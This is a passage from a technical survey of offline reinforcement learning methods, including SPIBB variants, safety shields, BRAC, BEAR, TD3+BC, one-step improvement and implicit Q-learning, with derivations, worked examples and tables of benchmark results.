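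The proof sums the effects of the policy's changes over the states the new policy visits, valuing each action by the expected return from taking it and then following the baseline. Each true value equals the logged average return plus an error. The new constraint ensures that the changes do no harm in any state when measured by the logged averages. The budget limits the effect of the errors to $\epsilon G_{\max}$ per state. Since the discounted number of visits adds up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, the new policy's return is at most $\epsilon G_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ below the baseline's.

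This argument requires independent returns for each state-action pair. Returns from overlapping stretches of one trajectory are not independent because they share many rewards. This is a problem for Scholl and colleagues' own test of the bound, which uses one long trajectory.

The test environment is Wet Chicken, a river divided into 25 squares, where a boat earns more the closer it stays to a waterfall but returns to the start if it goes over. When Scholl and colleagues tuned the algorithms for performance alone, they chose $\delta=1$ for every version of Soft-SPIBB, including the repaired one. The guarantee holds with probability at least $1-\delta$, which is zero at this setting, so it is vacuous.

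They therefore ran a second test with settings that give a useful bound. With $\epsilon=0.01$, a discount factor of 0.95 and $G_{\max}=40$, the repaired algorithm can lose at most 8 points. The baseline scores 29.5 and the optimal policy 43.1. The same bound would require SPIBB to have about two million records of a pair before changing it, so they left SPIBB out. They included DUIPI, an older algorithm that estimates the variance of each Q-value and prefers actions with a high value and a low variance. These are the average scores in the worst 1% of 10,000 runs:

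| Steps in log | Repaired Soft-SPIBB, Hoeffding bound | Repaired Soft-SPIBB, variance-based bound | DUIPI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 29.7 | 29.7 | 29.7 |
| 100,000 | 30.4 | 30.9 | 30.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 32.1 | 35.4 | 38.0 |

The variance-based bound helps because it requires fewer records when returns vary little. Even so, with a million steps of data from a 25-state world, the repaired algorithm got less than halfway from the baseline to the optimum. On the largest log, DUIPI did better and had a much tighter lower bound, 37.6 compared with 21.5 for Soft-SPIBB. But DUIPI's bound is only approximate, because it assumes normally distributed values and ignores correlations between their errors. No run violated any of the bounds, which suggests that they are loose.

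### When the baseline is unknown

SPIBB and Soft-SPIBB both need the baseline's action probabilities, which are unknown when the baseline is, for example, the decisions of doctors on a hospital ward. Simão and colleagues replace the baseline with a policy cloned from the data, which assigns equal probability to all actions in states that don't appear in the data.

If an algorithm with the true baseline loses at most $\zeta$ with probability $1-\delta$, their theorem says that the version with the clone loses at most

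$$\zeta+\frac{2R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{3|\mathcal S||\mathcal A|+4\ln(1/\delta')}{2N}}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta-2\delta'$. Here $R_{\max}$ is the largest absolute reward, $N$ is the number of trajectories, and the user chooses $\delta'$.

Raising SPIBB's threshold can reduce the error within $\zeta$, but it has no effect on the added term. Simão and colleagues point out that such a term is necessary. Without one, a person could take an empty log, pretend that an optimal policy had produced it, and obtain a guarantee of near-optimal performance. The term depends on the number of trajectories because steps within a trajectory depend on one another, so a million steps from three patients count as only three trajectories.

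In the random environments with 50 states and 4 actions, the largest logs had 2,000 trajectories. At that size, with $\gamma=0.95$ and $\delta'=0.05$, the added term is 15.6, although no return in these environments can exceed 1. Reducing the term to 0.1 would take about 49 million trajectories. The proof is also informal where it applies the original guarantee to the clone, because it treats the clone as a fixed policy that had collected the data, when the clone depends on the data.

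The experiments were much more encouraging. In the random environments, SPIBB and Soft-SPIBB did slightly better on average with the clone than with the true baseline. Simão and colleagues suggest that the new policy benefits when the clone overstates a good action's probability, while if the clone overstates a bad action's probability, the algorithm can plan a route that avoids the state where this happens. On the smallest logs, however, the unlucky runs were about as bad as the clone's.

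The helicopter task was harder. One clone used pseudo-counts and another was a neural network trained to predict the logged actions. The true baseline's average score was 2.27. Results over 1,000 logs of each size were:

| Method | Average, 3,000 transitions | Runs above baseline | Average, 10,000 transitions | Runs above baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural clone alone | 1.47 | 0.2% | 1.88 | 3.2% |
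| SPIBB, true baseline | 2.85 | 92.8% | 3.34 | 99.2% |
| SPIBB, neural clone | 2.29 | 58.2% | 2.97 | 97.3% |
| Soft-SPIBB, true baseline | 2.99 | 99.0% | 3.54 | 100% |
| Soft-SPIBB, neural clone | 2.48 | 76.0% | 3.30 | 99.6% |
| Reward-adjusted planning | 0.37 | 0.6% | 3.16 | 87.6% |
| Double DQN | −0.77 | 0.1% | 0.25 | 7.6% |

With 10,000 transitions, Soft-SPIBB performed almost as well without knowing the baseline as with it. It scored 3.45 with the pseudo-count clone, which scored only 1.26 on its own. With 3,000 transitions, about a quarter of the policies that Soft-SPIBB trained with the neural clone were worse than the true baseline. That is far better than Double DQN, but still a high failure rate for a setting such as a hospital. The researchers also tuned the settings in the simulator.

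### Getting more from the same log

Wienhöft and colleagues remove the factor $2^{|\mathcal S|}$ from SPIBB's theorem by describing each outcome as a series of yes-or-no questions. Suppose an action can lead to three states. Did it lead to the first? If not, did it lead to the second? Each question has two possible answers, so the proof has to bound only the error in a simple frequency, although there are more frequencies to cover. The logarithm in the theorem changes from

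$$\ln\frac{2|\mathcal S||\mathcal A|2^{|\mathcal S|}}{\delta}\qquad\text{to}\qquad\ln\frac{8|\mathcal S|^2|\mathcal A|^2}{\delta}.$$

The questions exist only in the proof, and the algorithm stays the same. The required number of records now grows with the logarithm of the number of states rather than roughly in proportion to it. In the 25-state gridworld, the requirement for an error term of 0.1 falls from 33 million records per pair to about 18 million. With 100 states and 90% confidence, it falls from about 100 million to 21 million, and a second bound, based on the beta distribution, lowers it to about 16 million.

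Wienhöft and colleagues ran SPIBB with a hand-picked threshold and calculated the loss that the old theorem allowed. They then reran it with the lower threshold that their own theorem, which uses a beta-based bound, requires for the same allowed loss. In the gridworld, the second version began to improve on the baseline with about half as much data. Someone could also have picked the lower threshold by hand, so the new theorem's contribution is to justify that choice. At practical thresholds, the loss that both theorems allow is still too large for the guarantee to be useful.

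Knowledge of the environment can save much more data. Simão and colleagues mention that Simão and Spaan had already adapted SPIBB to factored environments, where the state is made up of several variables that each depend on only a few others. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* instead uses probabilities that are the same in many places. For example, a robot on a slippery floor may have the same chance of slipping wherever it stands. If an action has 3 records in each of 20 such places, ordinary SPIBB with a threshold of 20 cannot change how often the policy takes that action in any of them. The parametric version can, because it pools the records into one count of 60. The user has to know which probabilities are equal, but not their values.

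A separate step discards some actions before using the log. It removes any action whose best possible result is worse than what the agent could guarantee from the same state, since no optimal policy uses such an action. This step requires knowing which transitions can occur, but not their probabilities.

The experiments tested both ideas on five environments, with 1,024 runs for each log size. Pooling reduced the data needed by more than two orders of magnitude in the gridworld and in a game of rock-paper-scissors against a biased opponent. Discarding actions reduced it by up to two orders of magnitude in a taxi task and a version of Pac-Man, but had no effect in the other three environments. A more exact way to find useless actions was too slow to be practical. One solver took 6 hours to establish that a single action could not be discarded, and another had not finished after 12 hours.

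Pooling made the worst runs worse because an unlucky estimate affects every place that shares it. Some policies fell further below the baseline than those of ordinary SPIBB. In rock-paper-scissors, raising the threshold from 200 to 1,000 suppressed this effect and kept the savings. All the losses were within the theorem's bound, but this is weak reassurance because the bound in the taxi task is a loss of about 2,895.

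All of these savings apply to environments with finitely many states. To run SPIBB in large state spaces, Castellini and colleagues (2023) combined it with Monte Carlo tree search, which plans by simulating possible futures from the current state. Neural networks add another difficulty because they might treat thousands of records in a log as similar even though the records call for different actions. The Soft-SPIBB paper states that the method has no safety guarantee with neural networks.

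### Limits on particular harms

*Multi-Objective SPIBB* (Satija et al., 2021) extended SPIBB with the Seldonian idea of limiting particular harms. According to Galesloot and colleagues, the method adds constraints on expected costs. Their own 2026 shield instead restricts individual actions.

To build it, the user lists the unsafe states, the target states and the transitions that can occur. The algorithm estimates each transition's probability from the log and puts a margin around it:

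$$\text{margin}=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta_T)}{2\,n(s,a)}},$$

where $\delta_T$ is the permitted error rate divided among all the transitions. For each action, it then finds the lowest probability, within these margins, of reaching a target without first entering an unsafe state. The calculation assumes that the agent acts as safely as possible afterwards. The shield blocks the action if the resulting risk of failure is not below a threshold $\theta$.

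If every state has at least one action that passes, the shield permits only actions that meet this standard in the true environment, with probability at least 90% in the experiments. The improvement guarantee is less clear, because SPIBB's proof assumes that the baseline it compares the new policy with also collected the log. The algorithm now uses the shielded baseline for that comparison, but the original baseline collected the log.

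The condition that some action passes is also harder to meet with small logs. Frozen Lake has 64 states and 4 actions, each with about three possible results. With 10 records of an action, the margin is about 0.69 on either side, which covers most of the range from 0 to 1. Reducing it to 0.07 takes 1,000 records. If no action passes, the program permits the one that comes closest and any that are nearly as good, and the guarantee no longer applies.

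Even where it applies, the guarantee covers only one decision at a time. Suppose $\theta=0.2$, the value in three of the four benchmarks, and an action has a 19% chance of disaster but otherwise leaves a safe route open. The shield permits this action and would permit a similar one at the next step, because it does not account for risks already taken. After five such actions, the chance of disaster is about 65%. Galesloot and colleagues accepted this simplification to keep the calculation tractable.

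In experiments with 1,000 runs per setting and baselines estimated from the log, shielding generally improved both average and worst-case returns, especially on small logs. The largest gains came in a version of Pac-Man with about 118,000 states, where the average over the worst 1% of shielded runs was higher than the average over all unshielded runs. In some benchmarks, however, the shielded baseline got worse as the log grew. A value of $\theta$ that suits a small log can be too permissive for a large one, because more data narrows the margins and lets more actions pass the fixed threshold, including some that the shield had correctly blocked.

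## Behavior-regularized actor-critic (BRAC)

SPIBB depends on counting records, which works poorly when states and actions are continuous. Other methods instead penalize distance from the behavior policy, usually measured against a clone of that policy. Wu and colleagues introduced behavior-regularized actor-critic (BRAC), a general form of this idea, in 2019 to find out which parts of earlier algorithms mattered. They started from BEAR, then the strongest method on their tasks.

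### BEAR and the support of the behavior policy

BCQ draws its candidate actions from an imitation model, which keeps its policy close to the behavior policy. Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2019) argue in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction* that this constraint is stricter than necessary. If the behavior policy acts almost at random, a policy that has to match its probabilities will also act almost at random, even when the good actions are clear from the logged data.

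Their algorithm, BEAR (bootstrapping error accumulation reduction), aims to restrict only which actions the policy can take, and not how often it takes them. The permitted policies are

$$\Pi_\varepsilon=\{\pi:\ \pi(a|s)=0\ \text{ whenever }\ \beta(a|s)<\varepsilon\},$$

where $\beta$ is the behavior policy and $\varepsilon$ is a threshold. In the worked log, a threshold of 0.05 excludes C, as the discrete version of BCQ can, while a threshold of 0.01 lets it in.

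Kumar and colleagues prove a bound for Q-learning that takes its maximum over a restricted set of policies $\Pi$. In the long run, the average gap between the learned policy's value and the optimal value is at most

$$\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Big[C(\Pi)\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal D}\Big[\max_{\pi\in\Pi}\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[\delta(s,a)]\Big]+\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\Delta(\Pi)\Big].$$

Here $\delta(s,a)$ bounds the error each round of backups adds, $C(\Pi)$ measures how poorly the log covers the states the permitted policies reach, and $\Delta(\Pi)$ measures the loss from excluding better policies. Enlarging the set of permitted policies increases the first term and reduces the second.

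A second theorem bounds $C(\Pi_\varepsilon)$, but very loosely, so the theorems describe the tradeoff without helping to choose $\varepsilon$. If $\gamma=0.99$, $\varepsilon=0.05$ and the rarest reachable state makes up one in a thousand of the logged states, the coefficient can be about 94,000, and the factor in front of the bracket multiplies it by another 9,900.

The practical algorithm cannot check the support directly, because the behavior policy is unknown. It uses the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares two sets of sampled actions. With $x_1,\dots,x_n$ from the new policy and $y_1,\dots,y_m$ from the behavior policy,

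$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\frac1{n^2}\sum_{i,i'}k(x_i,x_{i'})-\frac2{nm}\sum_{i,j}k(x_i,y_j)+\frac1{m^2}\sum_{j,j'}k(y_j,y_{j'}),$$

where $k$ is a similarity score that falls as two actions get further apart. The MMD is small when actions from different sets are about as similar as actions from the same set. With only four or five samples, it hardly distinguishes the behavior policy from a uniform spread over the same actions, so Kumar and colleagues use it as a rough test of support. The actor maximizes the lowest of several critics' estimates while keeping the average MMD below 0.05.

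Kumar and colleagues tested BEAR on simulated robots, using logs of a million transitions from partly trained policies as well as random and near-optimal logs. On the logs from partly trained policies, BEAR clearly beat both BCQ and unconstrained TD3, and BCQ often did about as well as behavioral cloning. On random logs, BCQ did poorly while unconstrained TD3 often did well, which makes sense because a random policy leaves no action out of distribution. Only BEAR learned well from both random and near-optimal data, although its performance sometimes declined during long training runs. Replacing MMD with KL divergence gave worse results on the logs from partly trained policies, even after hand-tuning, which Kumar and colleagues took as evidence for matching support instead of probabilities.

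### Two places for the penalty

BRAC subtracts a penalty $\alpha D(\pi,\beta)$ from the reward in every state, where $D$ is any measure of distance between two policies and $\alpha$ sets its strength. The critic minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a,r,s')\sim\mathcal D,\;a'\sim\pi}\Big[\Big(r+\gamma\big(\bar Q(s',a')-\alpha D(\pi(\cdot|s'),\beta(\cdot|s'))\big)-Q(s,a)\Big)^2\Big],$$

and the actor maximizes

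$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal D}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[Q(s,a)]-\alpha D(\pi(\cdot|s),\beta(\cdot|s))\Big].$$

Wu and colleagues call this version a value penalty. The alternative, policy regularization, keeps the penalty in the actor's objective and removes it from the critic's.

Unlike policy regularization, the value penalty takes future deviations into account. Suppose two actions both give no immediate reward. The first leads to a state with an estimated value of 5, where the new policy behaves just like the old one. The second leads to a state with an estimated value of 6, where the two policies differ by a divergence of 2.5. With $\gamma=0.9$ and $\alpha=1$, policy regularization gives the two actions targets of 4.5 and 5.4, so the second looks better. Under a value penalty, the second target falls to $0.9\times(6-2.5)=3.15$, so the first looks better. Policy regularization discourages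 unusual actions in the second state, but it does nothing to keep the agent from going there. This matters because the estimate of 6 depends on actions that the log contains rarely, if at all.

Several earlier algorithms are special cases of BRAC. BEAR uses policy regularization with MMD, a mixture of the highest and lowest critic estimates, and an $\alpha$ that rises when the MMD exceeds its limit and falls when it is below. BCQ sets $\alpha$ to zero in both objectives and restricts the form of the actor instead. KL control, which Jaques and colleagues had applied to logged dialogue, uses a value penalty with KL divergence. Soft actor-critic also fits, because its entropy bonus is equivalent to a KL penalty for distance from a uniform policy.

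### What mattered in the experiments

Wu and colleagues compared these choices on four simulated robots: Ant, HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d. For each robot, they trained a policy online until it reached a modest return, then recorded five logs of a million transitions each. One log came entirely from that policy. In the other four, 40% of the data came from the policy, 40% from a version with added noise, and 20% from purely random actions.

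For every variant and robot, they tried six learning rates for the actor and five penalty strengths. They kept the combination with the best average return over the five logs, measured by running the trained policies in the simulator. The reported results are averages over five random seeds.

Most of the complications in earlier algorithms turned out to be unnecessary:

| Design choice | Result |
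|---|---|
| Fixed or adaptive $\alpha$ | Fixed was modestly but consistently better |
| One, two or four critics | One sometimes failed; four were only marginally better than two |
| Lowest estimate or a mixture | Lowest was slightly better, except on Hopper |
| Value penalty or policy regularization | Value penalty was slightly better in most cases |
| MMD, KL or Wasserstein distance | No consistent winner |

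The first result also changes the interpretation of BEAR. At the recommended limit of 0.05, its adaptive $\alpha$ kept rising throughout training, which implies that the policy almost never satisfied the constraint. In practice, BEAR applied a large penalty rather than keeping the policy within a fixed limit.

The variant that used a value penalty with KL divergence was among the best. BCQ improved on the partly trained policy but was always clearly worse than this variant. Behavioral cloning never beat the partly trained policy, and soft actor-critic without a behavior penalty worked only on HalfCheetah.

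The result on distances contradicts Kumar and colleagues' evidence for support matching, possibly because of tuning. Wu and colleagues found that KL looked worse than MMD with settings tuned for MMD, but that the difference disappeared when they tuned each one separately. They also suggest that noise in these logs leads the robots into more varied states without varying their actions much in any single state. A support constraint would then have little advantage, though it might have more in smaller problems.

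### When the critic overwhelms the penalty

Later results on D4RL were much less even. *BRAC+* (Zhang, Kuppannagari and Prasanna, 2021) reports scores of 77.5 and 81.1 for BRAC's two versions on a medium-quality Walker2d log, where cloning scored 6.6. But on the Hopper log that mixes medium and expert data, BRAC's versions scored 1.9 and 0.8, while cloning scored 111.9. An algorithm that penalizes leaving the data can therefore fail on a log from which imitation learns almost perfectly.

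*Offline Reinforcement Learning with Fisher Divergence Critic Regularization* (Kostrikov, Tompson and colleagues, 2021) gives a small example of how this can happen. An action is a number between −1 and 1. The log contains 1,000 actions drawn uniformly from −0.25 to 0.25, with reward $|a|-0.125$, so the best logged actions are at the two ends of that range. Actions outside it are disastrous, but the log contains none. The researchers fit a clone with a Laplace distribution, whose log-probability falls linearly on either side of zero.

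With that clone, no penalty strength gives the right answer if the critic extrapolates the logged rewards linearly. For each unit of distance from zero, the estimated reward rises by 1 and the penalty rises by $\alpha/0.125$, where 0.125 is the average size of a logged action. If $\alpha$ is below 0.125, the policy goes past the data to the disastrous actions. If $\alpha$ is above 0.125, the policy chooses zero, the worst action in the log. Kostrikov and colleagues observed both kinds of failure when they trained a critic and varied $\alpha$. The problem is partly due to the clone, since a uniform distribution over the logged range would have ruled out all actions beyond it.

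In multi-step problems, the critic's estimates can also keep growing. Zhang and colleagues prove that under two conditions, the estimated value of the current policy rises with every round of training, even if the policy's KL divergence from the behavior policy is small. The critic must generalize so that the policy can always find a higher estimate, and each round must raise the estimates for the behavior policy's actions by enough. The theorem does not show that these conditions persist, but the estimates did diverge on three of six D4RL datasets. Both papers address the problem by penalizing steep slopes in the critic.

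### Choosing the strength without a simulator

Wu and colleagues concluded that good settings were perhaps the most important factor in offline performance. They tested whether the critic's estimates could rank the policies produced by 30 combinations of settings. Average learned Q-values predicted real returns poorly, even when the estimates had not diverged and looked reasonable.

Although the policies in these experiments learned only from the log, the penalty strength, which sets how closely a policy is anchored, was therefore chosen through trials in the real environment, which for a simulated robot is the simulator. Fu and colleagues later objected to this kind of tuning because a hospital could not do it. Estimating each policy's return from the log instead brings back the problems of importance sampling and long horizons, although ranking policies correctly is easier than estimating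 their returns exactly. Tuning was even harder with smaller logs, for which Wu and colleagues struggled in preliminary tests to find settings that worked reliably across random seeds.

Jackson, Berdica and colleagues (2025), in *A Clean Slate for Offline RL*, point out that many papers still report results after extensive tuning in the environment, without saying how many trials the tuning took. They propose reporting performance as a function of the number of trial episodes. In their simulations, a selection procedure chooses among eight trained policies, and each trial gives one noisy return.

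More trials did not always lead to a better choice. On a Hopper dataset, some policies trained with ReBRAC, a later relative of BRAC, had a lower average return than the best policies but a higher maximum return. Over the first few trials, the procedure became more likely to choose one of these "distractor" policies. Someone who can run only a few test episodes may therefore choose the wrong penalty strength because of one lucky run.

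Fellows, Wibault and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning*, tune without any trials in the real environment. Their method, TOReL, fits several models of the environment to the log, simulates each candidate policy in all of them, and picks the settings with the highest median predicted return. Predicted and real returns had a strong, statistically significant correlation in 18 of 28 tuning tasks. On four D4RL logs, a procedure that tuned in the real environment needed 5,000 to 36,000 additional steps there to match TOReL. On a fifth log, it had not matched TOReL when the trials ended.

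This is a big improvement on using the critic's estimates, but the correlation fell short in the other 10 tasks. Fellows and colleagues also acknowledge that predictions are biased when the log covers few of the relevant situations. The choice of penalty strength matters most when coverage is this limited.

### The best policy under a KL penalty

With KL divergence, the best policy has an exact formula. For a single state, the objective is

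$$\sum_a\pi(a)Q(a)-\alpha\sum_a\pi(a)\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\beta(a)}.$$

Define a candidate policy by

$$\pi^*(a)=\frac{\beta(a)\,e^{Q(a)/\alpha}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_a\beta(a)\,e^{Q(a)/\alpha}.$$

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives $Q(a)=\alpha\log\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\beta(a)}+\alpha\log Z$. Substituting this into the objective turns it into

$$\alpha\log Z-\alpha D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The first term does not depend on $\pi$. The divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when $\pi=\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the best policy.

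The formula multiplies each behavior probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the estimated value. A large $\alpha$ keeps the policy close to the behavior policy, while a small one makes it almost greedy among the actions $\beta$ sometimes takes. The same rule holds over many steps if $Q$ includes the future penalties, as *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* (2026) explains. Researchers also use it for robots that follow spoken or written instructions, as in *Potential-Guided Flow Matching for Vision-Language-Action Policy Improvement* (2026).

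In the worked log with $\alpha=0.2$, the weights before normalization are:

- A: $0.90\times e^{0.50/0.2}=10.96$
- B: $0.08\times e^{0.60/0.2}=1.61$
- C: $0.02\times e^{0.95/0.2}=2.31$
- D: $0\times e^{1.2/0.2}=0$

Dividing by their sum, 14.88, gives C a probability of about 16%, up from 2%. The policy's estimated value is 0.581, but its true value is only 0.449, compared with 0.500 for the behavior policy. Other strengths do not help:

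| $\alpha$ | A | B | C | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | 90% | 8% | 2% | 0.500 |
| 1 | 88% | 9% | 3% | 0.496 |
| 0.2 | 74% | 11% | 16% | 0.449 |
| 0.1 | 31% | 7% | 62% | 0.261 |
| 0.05 | 1% | 0% | 99% | 0.104 |

No finite $\alpha$ improves on the behavior policy here. B is worth 0.10 more than A, and C is worth 0.40 less. The behavior policy takes B four times as often as C, so the gain from B and the loss from C would cancel if both probabilities rose by the same factor. Because C has the higher estimated value, every finite $\alpha$ raises C's probability by a larger factor than B's, and the loss outweighs the gain.

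### Narrow and broad behavior

A single penalty strength also works poorly when the behavior policy is consistent in some states and varied in others. *Offline RL With Realistic Datasets* (2022) illustrates this with a narrow room, where the behavior policy nearly always does the same thing, and a wide one, where it does many things. A penalty strong enough to prevent bad actions in the narrow room also prevents the new policy from choosing the best action in the wide room.

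The KL formula shows the size of the effect. Suppose that in a broad state the behavior policy picks evenly among 20 actions, one of which is worth 1 more than the rest. In a narrow state, it takes one action 99.9% of the time and another 0.1%, and the critic wrongly rates the rare action 3 points higher. With $\alpha=1$, the new policy takes the bad action 2% of the time, but it takes the good one only 13% of the time. With $\alpha=0.2$, it takes the good action 89% of the time and the bad one nearly always. A support threshold of 1% would solve both problems, because it permits any probability for the good action and forbids the bad one.

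This is the strongest case for matching support, but MMD is an unreliable way to do it. Zhang and colleagues consider a behavior policy whose actions cluster around −2 and 2. If the new policy is a single bell curve, MMD is smallest when the curve is centered near 0, where the behavior policy almost never acts. KL divergence penalizes such a curve heavily. In their experiments on two logs that mixed medium and expert data, the MMD version failed to beat cloning, while the KL version did much better. *Offline RL With Realistic Datasets* keeps a distance penalty but varies its strength from state to state.

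### Distance from behavior is not lack of evidence

The KL penalty for always taking an action is $\alpha\log(1/\beta(a))$. Like the ratio in the discrete version of BCQ, it depends on the fraction of logged decisions that took the action, not on the number of records. C's penalty would therefore be the same in a log of 100,000 decisions with the same proportions as the worked log.

The larger log would correct C's estimate to nearly 0.10. With $\alpha=0.2$, the KL policy would be worth about 0.512, a small improvement on the behavior policy. But the log would also contain 8,000 records of B, more than enough to show that B is the best action and worth 0.60, and the new policy would still take B only 13% of the time. The same penalty is too weak for the small log and too strong for the large one. SPIBB with a threshold of 5 would earn 0.590 on the small log and 0.60 on the large one, because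 it counts records.

*The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare, 2020) compares penalties for distance from the logged behavior, called proximal penalties, with penalties for uncertainty about the outcome. Its proximal penalty is equivalent to an uncertainty penalty that treats every action as maximally uncertain, so a better estimate of uncertainty always gives a tighter penalty. With unlimited data, the uncertainty penalty disappears and the policy approaches the best one, but the proximal penalty remains. In a gridworld with up to 200,000 samples, the proximal algorithm improved on imitation but did not approach the optimum.

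Buckman and colleagues argue that a principled schedule for reducing $\alpha$ as the log grows would need an estimate of uncertainty, which could then replace the distance penalty altogether. They concede that distance penalties remain useful because, as of 2020, they knew of no way to compute a meaningful uncertainty bound for a neural network, whereas anyone can fit a clone of the behavior policy and measure the distance to it.

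Cloning introduces its own errors. In the worked log, the exact behavior policy never takes D, so the KL formula gives D a probability of zero no matter how high its estimate is. Suppose the clone wrongly gives D a probability of 1%, taken from A. With $\alpha=0.2$, D's weight is then $0.01\times e^{6}=4.03$ out of a total of 18.80, so the policy takes D about 21% of the time, and the policy's true value falls to 0.352. This error of one percentage point removes most of the protection against an action with no records, and a log of 100 decisions is too small to reveal it.

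A clone can also be overconfident. Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, trained neural-network clones that output a mean action and a spread. Away from the demonstrations, the spread shrank almost to zero. The KL penalty includes the squared distance from the clone's mean divided by twice the squared spread, so reducing the spread from 0.1 to 0.01 makes this term 100 times as large for the same distance. The penalty therefore pulls the policy most strongly toward the clone's least reliable predictions.

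Rudner and colleagues demonstrated this for agents that continue learning online and reach new states. As a remedy, they used a clone based on a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose spread grows with distance from the data, and learning became faster and more stable. The problem should affect BRAC less because it applies its penalty only in logged states.

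## From TD3+BC to flow policies: later ways to stay near the data

BRAC's penalty needs a clone of the behavior policy, and small errors in the clone can remove most of the penalty's protection. Several later methods don't use a clone, and the newest methods replace it with a much more flexible model.

### TD3+BC: one added term

Fujimoto and Gu (2021), in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, added a single imitation term to TD3, the successor to DDPG. The actor outputs one action $\pi(s)$ for each state and maximizes

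$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal D}\Big[\lambda\,Q(s,\pi(s))-\big(\pi(s)-a\big)^2\Big],\qquad \lambda=\frac{\alpha}{\text{average of }|Q(s,a)|}.$$

The second term compares the policy's action directly with the logged action, so TD3+BC doesn't need to fit a clone. The scaling in $\lambda$ matters because the two terms can differ greatly in size. Actions lie between −1 and 1, so the squared difference is at most 4 in each dimension, while Q-values can be in the thousands if the rewards are large. Dividing by the average size of the Q-values let the researchers use $\alpha=2.5$ on every task. A larger $\alpha$ means a weaker anchor, the reverse of its role in BRAC. The only other change was to rescale each state variable to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

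On 15 D4RL datasets from running and hopping robots, TD3+BC had an average score of 65.3. Fisher-BRC, which penalizes steep slopes in the critic, averaged 65.0. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) averaged 51.0, behavior cloning 39.7 and BRAC 18.9. CQL's published scores were higher than those its code produced in this comparison. Training took 39 minutes for TD3+BC, about 2 hours for Fisher-BRC and over 4 hours for CQL.

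Fujimoto and Gu also found a problem that average scores don't show. A policy with a good average could do very badly in one of its ten test episodes, and results changed a lot between the last few evaluations in training. Policies trained online with TD3 were much steadier. All the offline algorithms they tested, including their own, had this problem. They suspect that the policies generalize poorly to states missing from the log. A hospital would deploy one policy from one training run, so a good average over many runs would give it little assurance about that policy.

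The squared difference can pull the policy toward an action that nobody took. *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* (Choi, Cho and Hong, 2026) shows that averaging it over the logged actions in a state gives the squared distance between the policy's action and the mean logged action, plus a constant. If half the drivers in a log steer around an obstacle at −0.8 and the other half at 0.8, the mean is 0, so the imitation term pulls the policy toward driving straight ahead.

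### Improving on the behavior policy only once

TD3+BC alternates between evaluating its current policy and improving it, over a million training steps. Brandfonbrener, Whitney and colleagues (2021), in *Offline RL Without Off-Policy Evaluation*, tried improving once and then stopping. They first train a critic on the behavior policy, with the target

$$y=r+\gamma\,\bar Q(s',a'),$$

where $a'$ is the action that the log records in the next state. Every action in this backup comes from the log. They then train a policy against the finished critic, with a KL penalty or a similar restriction, and never evaluate the new policy.

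To make a fair comparison, they ran three versions with the same code and a KL penalty, choosing among six penalty strengths in the simulator each time:

| Log | One improvement | Several, each trained fully | Continual alternation |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium | 55.6 | 40.8 | 47.4 |
| Walker2d, medium | 85.6 | 75.9 | 75.4 |
| Hopper, medium | 83.3 | 53.0 | 54.2 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 102.1 | 101.3 | 82.7 |
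| HalfCheetah, random | 6.9 | 13.7 | 16.3 |
| Hopper, random | 7.8 | 15.4 | 9.7 |

Brandfonbrener and colleagues give two reasons why repeated improvement can do worse than a single step. First, as the policy moves away from the log, fewer records are relevant to evaluating it, so the estimates get noisier. Second, every round uses the same log and so repeats much the same errors. They model these errors as a false reward added to the true one, and each new policy is better than the last at collecting the false reward.

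Suppose the reward estimated from the log is 0.5 for each step spent in some state, but the true reward is −0.5, and all other rewards are zero. At each step there, the behavior policy stays with probability 0.1. With $\gamma=0.9$, a critic trained on that policy values the state at $0.5/(1-0.09)=0.55$. An improved policy will stay more often. If a later policy always stays, its critic values the state at $0.5/(1-0.9)=5$, although the true value is −5.

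The researchers tested this explanation by training new critics on separate data from the same behavior policy. These critics did not systematically overestimate the learned policies, so the bias came from reusing the log. The new critics' squared errors still tended to grow as the policies moved away from the behavior policy, which supports the other explanation too.

Repeated improvement did better on most of the random logs, which cover more of the alternative actions. When the researchers mixed random and medium HalfCheetah data, the one-step method did better even with a surprisingly small share of medium data. They could not say in general which environments favor the one-step method.

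### Implicit Q-learning

One step of policy improvement is not enough when the behavior policy seldom moves toward the goal. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021) tested a one-step method on a U-shaped maze, using a dataset of one optimal trajectory and 99 random ones. The method's value estimates fell too quickly with distance from the goal, because random behavior rarely gets there from far away, and the resulting policy was poor.

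Their own method, implicit Q-learning (IQL), backs up something close to the value of the best next action without evaluating any action outside the log. It trains a state-value function $V$ alongside the Q-function, using two losses:

$$L_V=\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal D}\Big[\big|\tau-\mathbf 1\{Q(s,a)<V(s)\}\big|\,\big(Q(s,a)-V(s)\big)^2\Big],$$

$$L_Q=\mathbb{E}_{(s,a,r,s')\sim\mathcal D}\Big[\big(r+\gamma V(s')-Q(s,a)\big)^2\Big].$$

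The indicator $\mathbf 1\{\cdot\}$ is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. At $\tau=0.5$, the first loss weights overestimates and underestimates equally, and $V$ becomes the average value of the logged actions. At $\tau=0.9$, it weights an underestimate nine times as heavily as an overestimate of the same size, so $V$ moves up toward the values of the better actions and becomes what is called the 0.9 expectile.

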